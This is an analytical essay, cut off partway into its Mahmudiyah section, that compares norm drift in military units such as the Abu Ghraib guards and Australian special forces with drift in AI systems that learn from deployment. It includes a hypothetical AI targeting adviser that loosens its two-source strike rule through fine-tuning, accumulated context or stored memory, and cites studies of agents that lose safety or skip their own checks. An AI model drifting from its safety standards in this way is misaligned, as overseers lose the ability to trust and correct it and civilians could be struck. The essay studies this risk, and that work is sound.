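# Norm Drift in Isolated Military Units and in AI Systems That Learn from Deployment

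## What norm drift means, for soldiers and for AI systems

Norm drift is the gradual movement of a group's or system's conduct away from its original standard, without a decision to abandon that standard. Many of the known cases come from armies. A small unit serves for months far from its own society, under commanders who ignore misconduct, and its members begin to do things that their army forbids. The best-documented example is the abuse of detainees by American guards at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Soldiers eventually go home, though, where family, civilian life and peacetime discipline hold them to ordinary expectations again. Many people suppose that this return, which specialists call reintegration, undoes some of the effects of deployment. Armed forces are now adopting AI systems, and engineers can build these systems to keep learning from the operations they take part in. These systems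 would have no family or civilian life to return to, so what would undo any drift they learned in war?

The question assumes that contact with home corrects soldiers' norms and that an AI system that learns from deployment would drift at all. Neither assumption is obviously true, and testing them requires a fairly strict definition of drift.

### Drift, orders, individual crimes and new rules

The closest earlier idea to norm drift is the "normalization of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan went to the archives expecting to find managers who had broken the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its decision procedure. Rubber seals in the booster rockets kept showing problems, engineers kept applying fixes,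 the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. NASA used each safe return as the standard for judging the next flight, so the standard slipped without anyone noticing. The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* applies the same idea to soldiers, whose first deviations may look merely efficient.

Whetham (2020), in *Special Operations Command*, an ethics review for the official inquiry into Australian special forces in Afghanistan, describes "a gradual erosion of standards over time" between 2007 and 2014. Nobody in the accounts he read, including the perpetrators, claimed that killing prisoners was legal. The killings became normal even though the soldiers knew they were crimes, whereas NASA's managers believed the risk they took was acceptable. A definition of norm drift that covers both cases has to be based on conduct rather than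 belief, so it can also cover a machine without any claim about what, if anything, the machine believes.

Norm drift does not include ordered crimes, because somebody decided on them. In *Rape as a Practice of War*, Wood (2018) distinguishes violence that an armed organization adopts as policy from violence that she calls a practice, which combatants drive and commanders tolerate. The massacre at My Lai, where American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers in 1968, contained both. Soldiers told army investigators that they understood they had orders, or at least permission, to kill civilians. None said this about the rapes that day, and the commander on the ground ordered his men to kill but told one soldier not to commit a rape.

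In the broad sense, opportunistic violence is violence against civilians that superiors neither planned nor authorized. Wood uses "opportunistic" only for acts with private motives and treats acts that comrades pressure one another to commit as a separate kind. Either kind can occur without drift, since some units arrive with bad habits. Drift requires the unit to change over time. Wood's model allows for this, because a recruit's preferences about violence shift in training and can shift again during deployment, until some combatants prefer acts they would once have abhorred.

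One soldier's crime is not drift either. Military inquiries often blame a few "bad apples", and Whetham grants that some people are likelier than others to commit atrocities. He rejects this as a full explanation of the Australian case, partly because nothing in the evidence suggested that soldiers were murdering detainees when the deployment began, so something must have changed. Brzezinski, in *Deviant Cohesion and Unauthorized Atrocities*, reaches a similar view of American soldiers who mutilated the dead in Vietnam. The practice was remarkably frequent even though military policy explicitly prohibited it. Brzezinski explains who took part by the social dynamics inside units, where strong bonds between comrades strengthened the desire for revenge. So, as a rough test, a crime is the soldier's own if his comrades would be shocked and report him, but it is also evidence about the group if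 they would have expected it.

A change to official rules can also alter conduct a great deal, but someone signs it and others can contest it. In practice, official change and drift are hard to separate. Whetham describes how Australian troops treated people who ran when a helicopter landed. Over time it became acceptable to shoot a runner who seemed to be heading for a firing position or a weapons cache, even if nobody saw a weapon. Eventually running could be enough, for women and children as well, and reports described the dead as manoeuvring tactically. Some of this change came from official interpretation and some from drift, but the reports made the two look alike.

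### Unit climate, command permissiveness and isolation

Unit climate is what members of a military unit believe is expected, tolerated and punished there. The US Army calls this command climate and measures it with surveys, usually by averaging soldiers' perceptions. Army researchers caution in *The Impact of Climate Strength on Relationships Between Command Climate and Outcomes* that an average can misrepresent a unit whose members disagree widely. This is a serious limitation for studying drift, because the group whose norms have drifted may be very small. Wood notes that investigations implicated every division of the US Army in sexual violence in Vietnam, while many platoons had no record of rape.

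*Casualties of Their Own Success* (Tripodi and Todd, 2017) is a study of the US Marine snipers who urinated on three Taliban corpses in 2011. Tripodi and Todd judge a strong command climate to be the most important influence on ethical conduct. The Army uses "command climate" to cover both what soldiers believe and what the commander does. It helps to separate the two, because a commander may give faultless orders to soldiers who have learned that nobody enforces them.

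Command permissiveness is commanders' approval of abuse, or their failure to set limits, inspect or punish. It doesn't require bad intent, since in Wood's scheme a commander who decides nothing tolerates abuse by default. In publishing the findings on Afghanistan, the Australian Department of Defence (2020) stated that the inquiry had found no evidence that troop and squadron commanders, or those above them, knew of the war crimes or were recklessly indifferent to them. It still held task group commanders responsible. Legal reviews and inquiries had taken place, but they lacked rigour and independence, and the unit's culture had absorbed or obstructed some of the people and procedures that should have checked it.

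Isolation here means a lack of correcting information or judgement from outside the group or system. A soldier could telephone home every evening and still be isolated if nobody at home heard what the unit had done that day. Distance is only one cause. According to Good Authority's *Australia discovered that its special forces committed war crimes in Afghanistan*, special forces are especially prone to subcultures that defy official rules because they are elite and insular and commanders often grant them independence. Whetham adds secrecy, which outlasted the need for it as the work became more routine, and the small size of the force, which meant the same people returned rotation after rotation and brought their habits with them.

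An isolated group lacks an outside standard, meaning a statement or judge of right conduct that the drifting group or system cannot change. The Geneva Conventions and an investigator from another command are both outside standards. People at home might be one too, if soldiers speak candidly to them and get a response.

### How an AI system can change after fielding

An AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers. These are its weights, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output in response to an input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a reward, and the weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Behavior also depends on the context, which is the text or data the model has before it while it works,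 such as its instructions, the exchange so far, or a sensor feed. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, express this as a probability, which can be written as π(a | θ, c): the chance of action a, given weights θ and context c. For a model of a given design, experience can alter later behavior only by altering θ or c. In practice this gives three routes: changing the weights, adding to the context during a task, and bringing in context from earlier tasks.

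A hypothetical targeting program analyzes drone video and radio intercepts and recommends buildings for an artillery unit to strike. Its makers trained it to recommend a building only when two independent sources indicate that it is military. They chose that threshold to respect distinction, the law-of-war rule that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

Retraining changes a model's weights with new data after the model is first built; engineers call small rounds of it fine-tuning. Suppose they fine-tune the adviser every month on the recommendations officers approved, and hurried officers have been approving strikes based on a single source. After a few rounds, the adviser routinely recommends strikes based on one source, though nobody wrote such a rule. The data record which recommendations officers approved, but may not include whether the buildings held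 any fighters. Retraining can also damage things it was never meant to change. Research in 1989 showed that successive updates to a neural network could overwrite what it had already learned, an effect that *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces under the name catastrophic interference. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) documents a loss of safety after models trained on their own output, even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful.

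A growing context can change a model's behavior within one long task without changing its weights. During a thirty-hour battle, the adviser's context fills with its own recommendations and the officers' replies. Early on, under time pressure, it recommends a strike based on one source, and an officer accepts. After forty similar exchanges, the reminder to require two sources is a few lines at the top of a long record that mostly shows strikes accepted on one. If the crew opens a new session, the adviser has the same weights but not that record, so it goes back to requiring two sources.

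Agent memory consists of notes or records that an AI system saves and reads again in later tasks. After one mission the adviser saves a note that white vans near a certain bridge were carrying ammunition. Weeks later, in another district, the software retrieves the note into a fresh context, and the adviser counts a white van as one of its two sources. Its conduct has changed although its weights have not. The note may well have been true when the adviser saved it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, see this as the typical danger of systems that store their experience: legitimate information becomes unsafe once the system reuses it more widely, or gives it more authority, than the original circumstances justified. They add that changes can also be stored in tools and working procedures that an agent rewrites for itself. Those also persist outside the weights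 from one task to the next, so they behave much like memory when tracing drift.

Of these routes, only retraining alters the weights, but memory can also have a powerful effect. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights and an external store of feedback reached 2.6 times the success rate of a version with an unchanging reference library, when both ran on Mistral Large. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies two agents that adapt only through stored experience, so any decline in safety must come from how they build and use memory.

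The routes also differ in how people can reverse them. Engineers can undo retraining exactly if they kept a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, but armies have no equivalent for soldiers. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't remove the saved notes, which someone has to clear separately. To notice that conduct has changed, people also need a standard that hasn't changed with it.

### Learning before fielding, learning after it, and not learning at all

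Most AI agents finish learning before they are deployed, which *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Engineers call this offline learning, while a system that keeps changing during use learns online. A common-sense compromise is for the developer to collect data from deployment, retrain the model, and test the new version before releasing it. The difference matters for drift because a test applies only to the version examined. Online learning can put an untested version into use at any moment, while the compromise gives outsiders time to inspect the new version before its release. Research interest has moved toward the later stages of learning. For example, the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) covers learning from a model's initial training through its deployment.

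An experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues shows the attraction of learning from deployment. They gave a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, which included repairing a software package and taking measurements in a simulated laboratory. With nothing carried over from task to task, the model succeeded 28.8 percent of the time. When it could see records of its earlier attempts, the best arrangement reached 49.4 percent, and adding continual updates to the weights raised that to 51.6 percent. Agents with the records looked things up less and finished sooner, but they often skipped inspecting the case at hand and checking their own work. Updating the weights by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, helped to restore the checks. The rewards came from automatic graders that the agent could not alter. Such an outside standard is easy to provide in software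 but seldom available on a battlefield.

Drift in the model stops if all the routes are removed. With fixed weights, no memory and a fresh context for each task, the targeting adviser has the same probability of giving any particular answer to a given input on its three-hundredth day as on its first, though single answers may still vary because such models choose partly at random. The adviser may also make more mistakes as the war changes. If the enemy swaps vans for motorcycles, for example, a model with old weights will misjudge the new traffic. This is a failure to adapt, not drift, because the standard in the weights has not changed. The officers, however, may come to accept recommendations that they would once have checked, and then the conduct of the whole team drifts even though the model stays the same. Freezing the model therefore deals with only part of the problem, and it means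 giving up gains like those Mirtaheri and colleagues measured.

### Why the two bodies of evidence need separate weighing

Evidence about soldiers does not, on its own, show whether AI systems will drift. The fact that military units drifted does not mean that machines will, and even if machines feel no hatred, that does not mean they will keep their norms.

Researchers' knowledge of norm drift among soldiers comes largely from inquiries, which begin after a crime. Units that faced the same pressures and behaved well attract no inquiry, so the findings are a poor guide to how often those pressures lead to abuse. Whetham drew on interviews that allowed hearsay, and he acknowledges that accounts from the victims and their families are entirely absent. Researchers can't rerun a deployment under a different commander, but they can do almost the same thing with an AI system by giving one model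 the same tasks in the same order and changing one thing. These experiments don't reproduce the conditions of war, though. The agents repair code and query databases, where a wrong answer harms no one and a program can usually detect it.

The causes may differ as well. Whetham borrows an idea from the criminologists Grasmick and Green, that three things restrain people from breaking a rule: commitment to it, fear of others' disapproval and the expectation of punishment. He shows that all three weakened in the Australian case, and that fatigue and a lost sense of purpose added to the decline. A language model that engineers retrain on officers' approvals may have none of these restraints in any measurable form, yet its conduct can still change. The change can also spread further, because a single update can send new weights to every adviser in an army, whereas a platoon's habits can stay in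 the platoon.

Drift also need not follow the same course in soldiers and AI systems. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied context drift, a model's gradual departure from its original goal as a conversation lengthens. At each turn, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to its next words with those of a stronger reference model that had access to the goal. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become less alike. In simulated conversations with shops and airlines, the divergence hovered around a steady level, although it was commonly expected to grow without limit. Restating the goal partway through lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for one model.

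According to Whetham, standards among the Australian soldiers kept falling for years. The contrast does not settle whether machines are safer. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, and Dongre and colleagues distinguish context drift from alignment drift, which is a departure from intended policies or values. Their experiments measured how well a model kept track of a customer's request, not whether it would loosen a rule about whom to attack.

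## Abu Ghraib: what the official inquiries found

Standards among the Australian soldiers in Afghanistan fell over several years, but at Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad, most of the serious abuse happened within about a month. The 372nd Military Police Company, an Army Reserve unit with no training as prison guards, took over there on 15 October 2003. In *AR 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*, Major General Antonio Taguba blamed both the guards who committed the crimes and the supervisors who failed to oversee them. Almost every witness dated the serious abuse to late October and early November, according to Scoop's *Full Text* of his report. So if norms drifted at Abu Ghraib, either they drifted very fast or much of the drift happened before these guards arrived.

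### The prison in late 2003

Abu Ghraib, the largest of about 17 American detention sites in Iraq, held up to 7,000 people in October 2003. The Independent Panel to Review DoD Detention Operations (2004), chaired by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, counted 92 military police there, or about one guard for every 75 detainees. At the American prison at Guantanamo Bay, the ratio was about one to one. Many detainees at Abu Ghraib lived in tents, but the notorious crimes took place in two indoor tiers of cells. Tier 1A held people whom intelligence staff wanted to question, and Tier 1B held detainees whom the guards considered dangerous or troublesome.

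Two brigades worked at the prison under separate commanders. The 800th Military Police Brigade, under Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, supplied the guards through its 320th Battalion, which included the 372nd Company. The 205th Military Intelligence Brigade, under Colonel Thomas Pappas, ran the interrogations through a center it had assembled from six units, with civilian contractors filling some of the vacancies.

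Taguba found that guards punched, slapped and kicked detainees (*Taguba Report*, reproduced by Outside the Beltway). They kept detainees naked for days, photographed them in sexual poses and piled naked men on top of one another. They stood a hooded man on a box and attached wires to his body to simulate electric torture. Soldiers frightened detainees with unmuzzled dogs, and at least one dog bit and severely injured a man. Taguba also found credible detainees' accounts of beatings with a chair and a broom handle, threats of rape and a sexual assault with an object.

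Corporal Charles Graner and Staff Sergeant Ivan Frederick, who worked the night shift and had both worked in civilian prisons, were at the center of the abuse. Colonel Henry Nelson, an Air Force psychiatrist on Taguba's team, identified them as the ringleaders in his assessment for the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 investigation*, but he stressed that others collaborated. In early November, guards stacked seven naked men in a pyramid as punishment for a riot in one of the tent camps, and other soldiers stopped by to watch. The abuse was common knowledge among enlisted soldiers, but nobody reported it until January 2004, when Specialist Joseph Darby gave investigators a disc of the guards' photographs. Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers, and Graner received the longest sentence, ten years.

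### Four inquiries with different mandates

Taguba's inquiry came first. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded the American forces in Iraq, requested it on 19 January 2004. It covered only the military police brigade, including the many detainee escapes and poor record-keeping. Taguba's team reviewed photographs, videos and about fifty statements that criminal investigators had already taken, then interviewed officers and soldiers. He described the kinds of abuse but did not try to count cases. He also recommended a separate inquiry into the intelligence staff, who were outside his mandate.

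Major General George Fay and Lieutenant General Anthony Jones carried out that inquiry. At the Department of Defense's *Special Defense Department Briefing on Results of Investigation of Military Intelligence Activities* (2004), officials said that Taguba had concentrated on the police brigade and Fay and Jones on the intelligence brigade, with some overlap. According to Slate, Fay and Jones drew on 170 interviews and found 54 soldiers and contractors responsible for or complicit in the abuses. Half of them belonged to the intelligence brigade.

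Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld appointed the Schlesinger panel in May 2004 to advise him on detention operations worldwide. It found that American forces had detained about 50,000 people in Afghanistan, Iraq and Guantanamo, and that there had been about 300 allegations of abuse. Investigators had completed 155 cases and substantiated 66: 55 in Iraq, eight at Guantanamo and three in Afghanistan. Only about a third of the 66 involved interrogation. The panel relied mainly on other investigations and did not have full access to information about the CIA. It interviewed senior officials, including Rumsfeld, as well as generals and colonels, but no guards, interrogators or detainees, so it was better placed to judge headquarters than to explain the abuse on the night shift.

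The Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, finished its own inquiry in November 2008. Its staff interviewed more than 70 people and used official documents to trace how harsh interrogation methods were approved and spread.

The totals measure different things. The panel counted 66 substantiated cases in three places, while Fay and Jones examined 44 alleged incidents at Abu Ghraib alone. Their figure of 54 is a count of people. None of these totals shows how common abuse was, because they all depend on someone having reported it. The panel noted that the chain of command had ignored reports in nearly 10 percent of the alleged cases.

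### What the guards learned to expect

The guards knew very little about their job. Taguba found that neither the 320th Battalion nor the 372nd Company had trained for detention work before deploying, and that few if any copies of the Geneva Conventions reached the guards or the detainees. The brigade had cancelled a large detention exercise planned for the summer of 2002 because the Army had called up many of the brigade's soldiers for other duties after the September 11 attacks. By contrast, military police at Guantanamo got ten days of training. A sergeant major told Taguba that the guards at Abu Ghraib heard a briefing on the Conventions at every shift change, but no other witness supported him, and Taguba did not find him credible.

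With so little training to fall back on, the company commander let sergeants with civilian prison experience run the night shift, which the Schlesinger panel called a significant error of judgement. Sergeant Javal Davis, one of the accused, told investigators he had heard that Tier 1A had different rules but never saw any in writing. He saw prisoners made to do things that he questioned morally, but he said nothing because he assumed somebody would have spoken up if this were outside the guidelines. He said the intelligence staff also seemed to approve and complimented Graner on how quickly prisoners were giving answers. Davis had an obvious motive to shift the blame, but a specialist named Jason Kennel also described requests from intelligence staff to take away prisoners' mattresses, sheets and clothes, and said they would have to give him paperwork for that.

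Some soldiers had already seen abuse bring few consequences. In May 2003, four soldiers of the 320th Battalion kicked and beat detainees at Camp Bucca, another prison in Iraq. Soldiers from another company reported them and the Army brought charges. But Taguba found no evidence that Karpinski reminded her brigade of the rules afterwards, or that the battalion commander retrained his soldiers. In August, nearly two months before the 372nd took over at Abu Ghraib, an intelligence soldier beat a handcuffed detainee there while officers and sergeants watched, according to Nelson.

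Taguba and Nelson, the psychiatrist on his inquiry, disagreed about how much this mattered. Nelson thought that lenient discipline had taught soldiers they could get away with abuse. Karpinski similarly told Taguba that plea bargains in the Bucca cases had shown soldiers that the worst they could expect was a trip home. Taguba rejected this because the Bucca cases did not end until 29 December 2003, weeks after the main abuses at Abu Ghraib. These dates refute the claim about plea bargains, but they do not rule out Nelson's broader point, because soldiers could have noticed by October that five months had passed and little had changed.

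The 372nd also inherited some of its practices. The company that guarded the prison before it, the 72nd Military Police Company from Nevada, had objected in writing to the intelligence brigade's practice of keeping detainees naked, but the practice was routine when the 372nd arrived. Others had already lowered the Army's standard, which helps to explain how the 372nd's soldiers reached such extreme conduct so quickly.

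### How interrogation rules travelled to Iraq

The Schlesinger panel traced in detail how interrogators had brought the practice of stripping prisoners to Abu Ghraib from elsewhere. The Army's interrogation manual listed 17 approved methods. In February 2002 President George W. Bush determined that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the conflict with al Qaeda, though he ordered humane treatment as a matter of policy. That December Rumsfeld approved 16 more techniques for Guantanamo, where some detainees were resisting questioning. He withdrew most of them six weeks later after the Navy's top lawyer raised concerns, and in April 2003 he issued a new list for use only at Guantanamo. Interrogators there used the additional techniques on only two detainees.

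In Afghanistan, meanwhile, interrogators were removing detainees' clothes, depriving them of sleep, holding them in stress positions and exploiting their fear of dogs. Special operations forces wrote a set of these techniques into their standard procedures in February 2003. A military intelligence battalion had helped those forces with interrogations, and that summer one of its companies moved to Abu Ghraib. The officer in charge, whose only guidance was the Army manual, drafted rules for Iraq that were almost a copy of the Afghan ones.

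Major General Geoffrey Miller, who commanded Guantanamo, arrived in Iraq at the end of August as an adviser and brought Rumsfeld's April list as a possible model. He pointed out that the Geneva Conventions did apply in Iraq. On 14 September Sanchez nevertheless authorized a dozen techniques that were not in the manual, including five that went beyond the Guantanamo list. His superiors at Central Command found the policy unacceptably aggressive, and on 12 October he replaced it with a milder one. But the new policy drew on the manual's 1987 edition, which let interrogators control a detainee's food, clothing and shelter. The Army had removed that passage in 1992. Three days after Sanchez signed the new policy, the 372nd took over the prison.

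Part of the change was official, since several of these documents were signed. But nobody decided that methods meant for a few resistant prisoners in Cuba should become routine for Iraqis whom the Geneva Conventions protected. The methods became routine because interrogators took them from one place to the next without the safeguards.

Miller also recommended that guards actively help in "setting the conditions" for interrogation. At Guantanamo this mostly meant passing on observations about a prisoner's mood and conversations. At Abu Ghraib nobody defined the phrase, and guards and interrogators had different commanders. Major General Donald Ryder, the Army's senior police officer, inspected the detention system in October and November and concluded that nobody had asked the police brigade to change its procedures for this purpose. Taguba found that the brigade's commanders had received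 no such order, but that interrogators had directly asked guards on the tiers to help in this way.

### Whether policy from Washington caused the abuse

The Schlesinger panel found no evidence that senior officials had a policy of abuse. No approved procedure allowed what happened, and the acts in the photographs were not part of authorized interrogations or directed at intelligence targets. The panel found that confused and changing rules contributed to a belief that harsher methods were acceptable, and it placed responsibility at higher levels, including the Defense Department. But it treated the photographed abuse as the work of a few soldiers under weak local leaders.

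The Senate committee was harsher, finding that the abuse was not simply the work of a few soldiers acting on their own, because stripping, stress positions and intimidation with dogs appeared in Iraq only after officials had approved them for Guantanamo and Afghanistan. The committee concluded that Rumsfeld's December 2002 authorization and the policies that followed led soldiers to believe that physical pressure and degradation were appropriate for detainees.

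The two inquiries largely agree about how the techniques travelled but disagree about which abuses this history explains. It explains a good deal about abuse during interrogations, where soldiers could point to methods that were, or had recently been, on a list of techniques. It explains much less about the pyramid of naked men who had taken part in a riot, since no list ever included that treatment.

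Policy may still have had an indirect effect, and the best argument for this comes from an appendix to the panel's own report. Interviews at the prison showed that stripping began as an interrogation technique and grew into keeping whole groups naked for long periods. Clothing is a social practice, so removing it may have made detainees seem less human to the guards who saw them every day. If so, a policy meant to put pressure on prisoners also changed the guards, without ordering anything they did on the night shift. Nobody has tested this explanation for Abu Ghraib, but it fits the sequence of events better than either the theory that guards were following orders or the idea that policy was irrelevant.

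### Supervisors who were absent or unsure of their authority

The police brigade formally belonged to one headquarters and took its daily direction from another, while the intelligence staff at the prison reported to a third office. The Schlesinger panel concluded that, as a result, no single person was responsible for overseeing operations at Abu Ghraib. On 19 November Sanchez's command tried to improve security by putting Pappas, the intelligence commander, in charge of the whole base. Inquiries rightly criticized this order for making it even less clear who had authority over the guards, but it came after the worst abuses, so it can't have caused them.

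The battalion commander's absence matches the dates of the abuse much more closely. Near the end of October, Karpinski sent Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Phillabaum to Kuwait for about two weeks, apparently to relieve the pressure on him. She asked an officer who already commanded another battalion to cover for him. Taguba found no written orders for the change and no sign that anyone had told the soldiers. During those weeks, guards on the night shift were committing the crimes shown in the photographs.

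Supervisors checked little even when they were present. Guards filled the official journals with flippant comments, and Taguba saw no indication that anyone in the chain of command had read them. Karpinski approved recommendations from earlier investigations into escapes but did not follow up on them. The panel concluded that by failing to communicate standards, the local commanders gave soldiers a sense that they tacitly approved of abuse.

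### Danger, exhaustion and outsiders who missed the signs

Insurgents fired mortars at the prison 25 times in July 2003. One attack in August killed five detainees and wounded 67. The soldiers had no dining hall, shop or recreation facilities. Taguba found that many in the brigade had expected to go home once the prisoners from the invasion were released, but learned in early summer that they would stay to run Iraqi prisons. Morale fell, and their commanders did little about it. Reservists who reached their legal limit of two years' service then began to leave, and the Army had no system for replacing them.

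The brigade also allocated its soldiers poorly. Under Army doctrine, a battalion was supposed to guard about 4,000 detainees, yet one battalion at Abu Ghraib held between 6,000 and 7,000 while another guarded roughly a hundred important prisoners elsewhere. When Karpinski complained of shortages, her superiors told her to move soldiers around.

Hardship of this kind is distinct from isolation, but the two were connected because a short-staffed prison under fire has few people to spare for checking on the night shift. Outsiders did come to Abu Ghraib. Ryder's team toured Iraq's prisons while the abuse was going on and missed it. Inspectors from the International Committee of the Red Cross visited twice in October 2003 and reported their concerns, but commanders did not respond adequately. On at least one occasion, soldiers moved six to eight unregistered prisoners around the building to hide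 them from a Red Cross team. The unit therefore had access to an outside standard, but the inspectors could not compel anyone to act, and soldiers could control part of what the inspectors saw.

### The psychological explanation and its weak point

An appendix to the Schlesinger panel's report argues that social psychology made abuse of some kind entirely predictable. It relies largely on the Stanford prison experiment, which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues ran in 1971. They screened 24 young men for signs of mental illness and made each one a guard or a prisoner in a mock prison. They stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days because some guards had become creatively cruel. Because they had assigned the roles at random, they concluded that the situation, rather than the guards' personalities, had caused the behavior.

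Their account of how the guards changed closely resembles norm drift. Whenever the prisoners seemed to pose a threat, the guards became harsher, and that harshness became the baseline for the next day. The most hostile guard on each shift became its leader. Milder guards did not join in fully, but they never interfered. The guards' aggression kept increasing even though they spent nearly 16 hours a day away from the mock prison. This counts against the hope that ordinary life automatically resets people's standards, and raises a doubt about Nelson's recommendation to give guards at Abu Ghraib regular rest away from the camps.

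The appendix adds several ideas about how decent people come to accept cruelty. Dehumanization means seeing others as less than fully human, so that ordinary moral rules seem not to cover them. Moral disengagement, a concept from the psychologist Albert Bandura, refers to ways of switching off one's own conscience:

- justifying harm by a good purpose, such as saving lives through intelligence
- giving it a mild name, such as "softening up"
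- comparing it with something worse, which is easy in a war
- passing responsibility to superiors, or spreading it across a group
- ignoring or playing down the harm
- blaming the victims

Davis's statement fits several of these, especially the passing of responsibility. However, a list this long will fit almost any atrocity after the fact. It describes how the guards may have lived with what they did, but it is little help in predicting which guards will commit abuse.

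The Stanford evidence has also weakened a great deal since 2004. In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier published a study based on the experiment's archives and interviews with some participants. He found that Zimbardo's team had given the guards precise instructions about how to treat the prisoners, and had not told them that they were subjects too. Many of the ideas came from a mock prison that students had run a few months earlier. Data collection was incomplete and biased, and the participants seldom forgot that the prison was a simulation. The guards may therefore have been trying to help the researchers rather than sliding into cruelty by themselves.

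The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher got a different result in 2001, in a study that the BBC filmed and broadcast. They too divided men at random into guards and prisoners, 15 in all, but they did not coach the guards. The guards were uneasy about their power and never united. The prisoners did unite, and on the sixth day they broke out and ended the guards' rule. Everyone then tried to live as a commune of equals. When that began to fail, some participants planned a harsher regime, and the researchers stopped the study on the eighth day. Haslam and Reicher concluded that people become tyrants when they identify with a group whose goals seem to require it, rather than automatically when they are given a role.

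Zimbardo objected that the television cameras made the BBC study artificial, and with 15 participants it is limited evidence on its own. But together with Le Texier's findings, it suggests that power over prisoners does not produce abuse by itself and that encouragement from people in authority matters a lot. This arguably makes the Stanford experiment a closer match for Abu Ghraib, where, if Davis is right, intelligence staff praised Graner for his results. It also shifts the explanation from the prison setting toward command permissiveness.

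### Testing the "bad apples" account

Strain alone does not explain the abuse, because many soldiers under the same strain did not behave that way. The 72nd Military Police Company guarded the same prison under mortar fire and worked with the same intelligence brigade, but it kept tight control of its procedures and put its objections in writing. The day shift of the 372nd had the same training and commanders as the night shift. The Schlesinger panel concluded that the abuse on Tier 1 would not have taken place if the night shift's sergeants had acted more like the day shift's. Navy dog handlers at the prison set clear limits on how interrogators could use their animals, while some Army handlers let theirs terrorize prisoners.

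These comparisons show that individuals mattered, especially the few who ran a shift. Some of the offenders had histories of misconduct from long before Iraq, so not all of them were good soldiers whom a bad place had transformed. Nelson summarized the case as "predisposition + opportunity = criminal behavior". The formula is sensible, though investigators have to be careful not to infer the predisposition from the crime.

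The "bad apples" account still does not fully explain the abuse. Fay and Jones held 54 people responsible or complicit, far more than the handful in the photographs, and Nelson found that even officers had witnessed abuse on several occasions. Many of the guards' comrades knew about it and some came to watch, but only Darby went to the investigators.

The comparison with the 72nd is also limited because that company left before the insurgency peaked in the autumn and before the worst of the staff shortages, so nobody knows whether it would have held its standards for another three months. The panel approved of the arrangements at Bagram in Afghanistan, where a full-time military lawyer worked on site and an inspector general provided independent oversight. But in December 2002 American soldiers there had beaten two detainees, who then died, so good arrangements on paper are not proof of good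 conduct.

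## Inquiries into three other units: Somalia, Mahmudiyah and Afghanistan

At Abu Ghraib, poor training, absent supervisors, mortar fire and imported interrogation methods came together within a few weeks, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the abuse. Three other well-documented cases involved different combinations of factors. A Canadian regiment already had poor discipline before it went to Somalia. An American platoon in Iraq lost several of its leaders in two weeks, while other platoons in its company kept their leaders. Australian special forces went home between tours of Afghanistan, so their case is the most relevant to whether time at home restores soldiers' standards.

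### The Canadian Airborne Regiment in Somalia

The Canadian Airborne Regiment, a parachute unit, arrived in Somalia in December 1992 as part of an American-led mission to protect food deliveries. A Canadian army study had already noted a relatively high number of assaults in the regiment in 1985, and the other regiments that supplied its soldiers did not always send their best. The worst trouble was in 2 Commando, one of its three rifle companies, whose members kept displaying the Confederate battle flag after commanders banned it. In October 1992 soldiers burned a duty sergeant's car. The commanding officer, Lieutenant Colonel Paul Morneault, wanted to leave 2 Commando in Canada unless the culprits came forward. His superior disagreed and had him replaced, and 2 Commando went to Somalia.

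The new commander, Lieutenant Colonel Carol Mathieu, told his officers in January 1993 that soldiers could shoot at thieves running away from the Canadian camp. On 4 March a patrol left out food and water as bait, then shot two Somali men from behind as they fled, killing one. On 16 March soldiers of 2 Commando caught a 16-year-old, Shidane Arone, near the camp. Their company commander, Major Anthony Seward, had told his subordinates that they could abuse prisoners. Master Corporal Clayton Matchee and Private Kyle Brown beat Arone to death over several hours and photographed each other with him. Other soldiers looked in or heard his cries but did not stop the beating.

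A court-martial sentenced Brown to five years for manslaughter and torture. Matchee suffered brain damage in a suicide attempt and never stood trial. Seward served three months for negligence, and a court-martial acquitted Mathieu.

The government announced in January 1995 that it would disband the regiment, after Canadian television showed videos of its members making racist remarks and taking part in degrading initiation rites. It did so that March, as a public commission under the judge Gilles Létourneau was starting work. The commission's report, *Dishonoured Legacy* (1997), blamed failures of leadership up to the highest ranks. It found that senior officers had sent a unit that was not fit to go, had prepared it for a different peacekeeping mission elsewhere in Somalia, and had given soldiers too little training in the rules for opening fire. The government ended the inquiry before the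 commissioners could examine Arone's killing in detail, so their evidence is thinnest on the deployment's best-known crime.

Isolation cannot explain much of this. The regiment's discipline was already poor at its base in Ontario, where soldiers lived among families and under ordinary peacetime law, and Arone died only about three months into the tour. The biggest change in Somalia was in what commanders allowed, first in shooting at thieves and then in handling prisoners. Norms may still have drifted during those weeks, but from a low starting point and with officers' encouragement.

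### The platoon at Mahmudiyah

On 12 March 2006 four American soldiers left their checkpoint near Mahmudiyah, south of Baghdad, and went to a nearby house. They raped 14-year-old Abeer al-Janabi and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. The soldiers belonged to 1st Platoon of Bravo Company, part of a battalion of the 101st Airborne Division. The journalist Jim Frederick reconstructed the platoon's year in Iraq in *Black Hearts* (2010), drawing heavily on interviews with its members.

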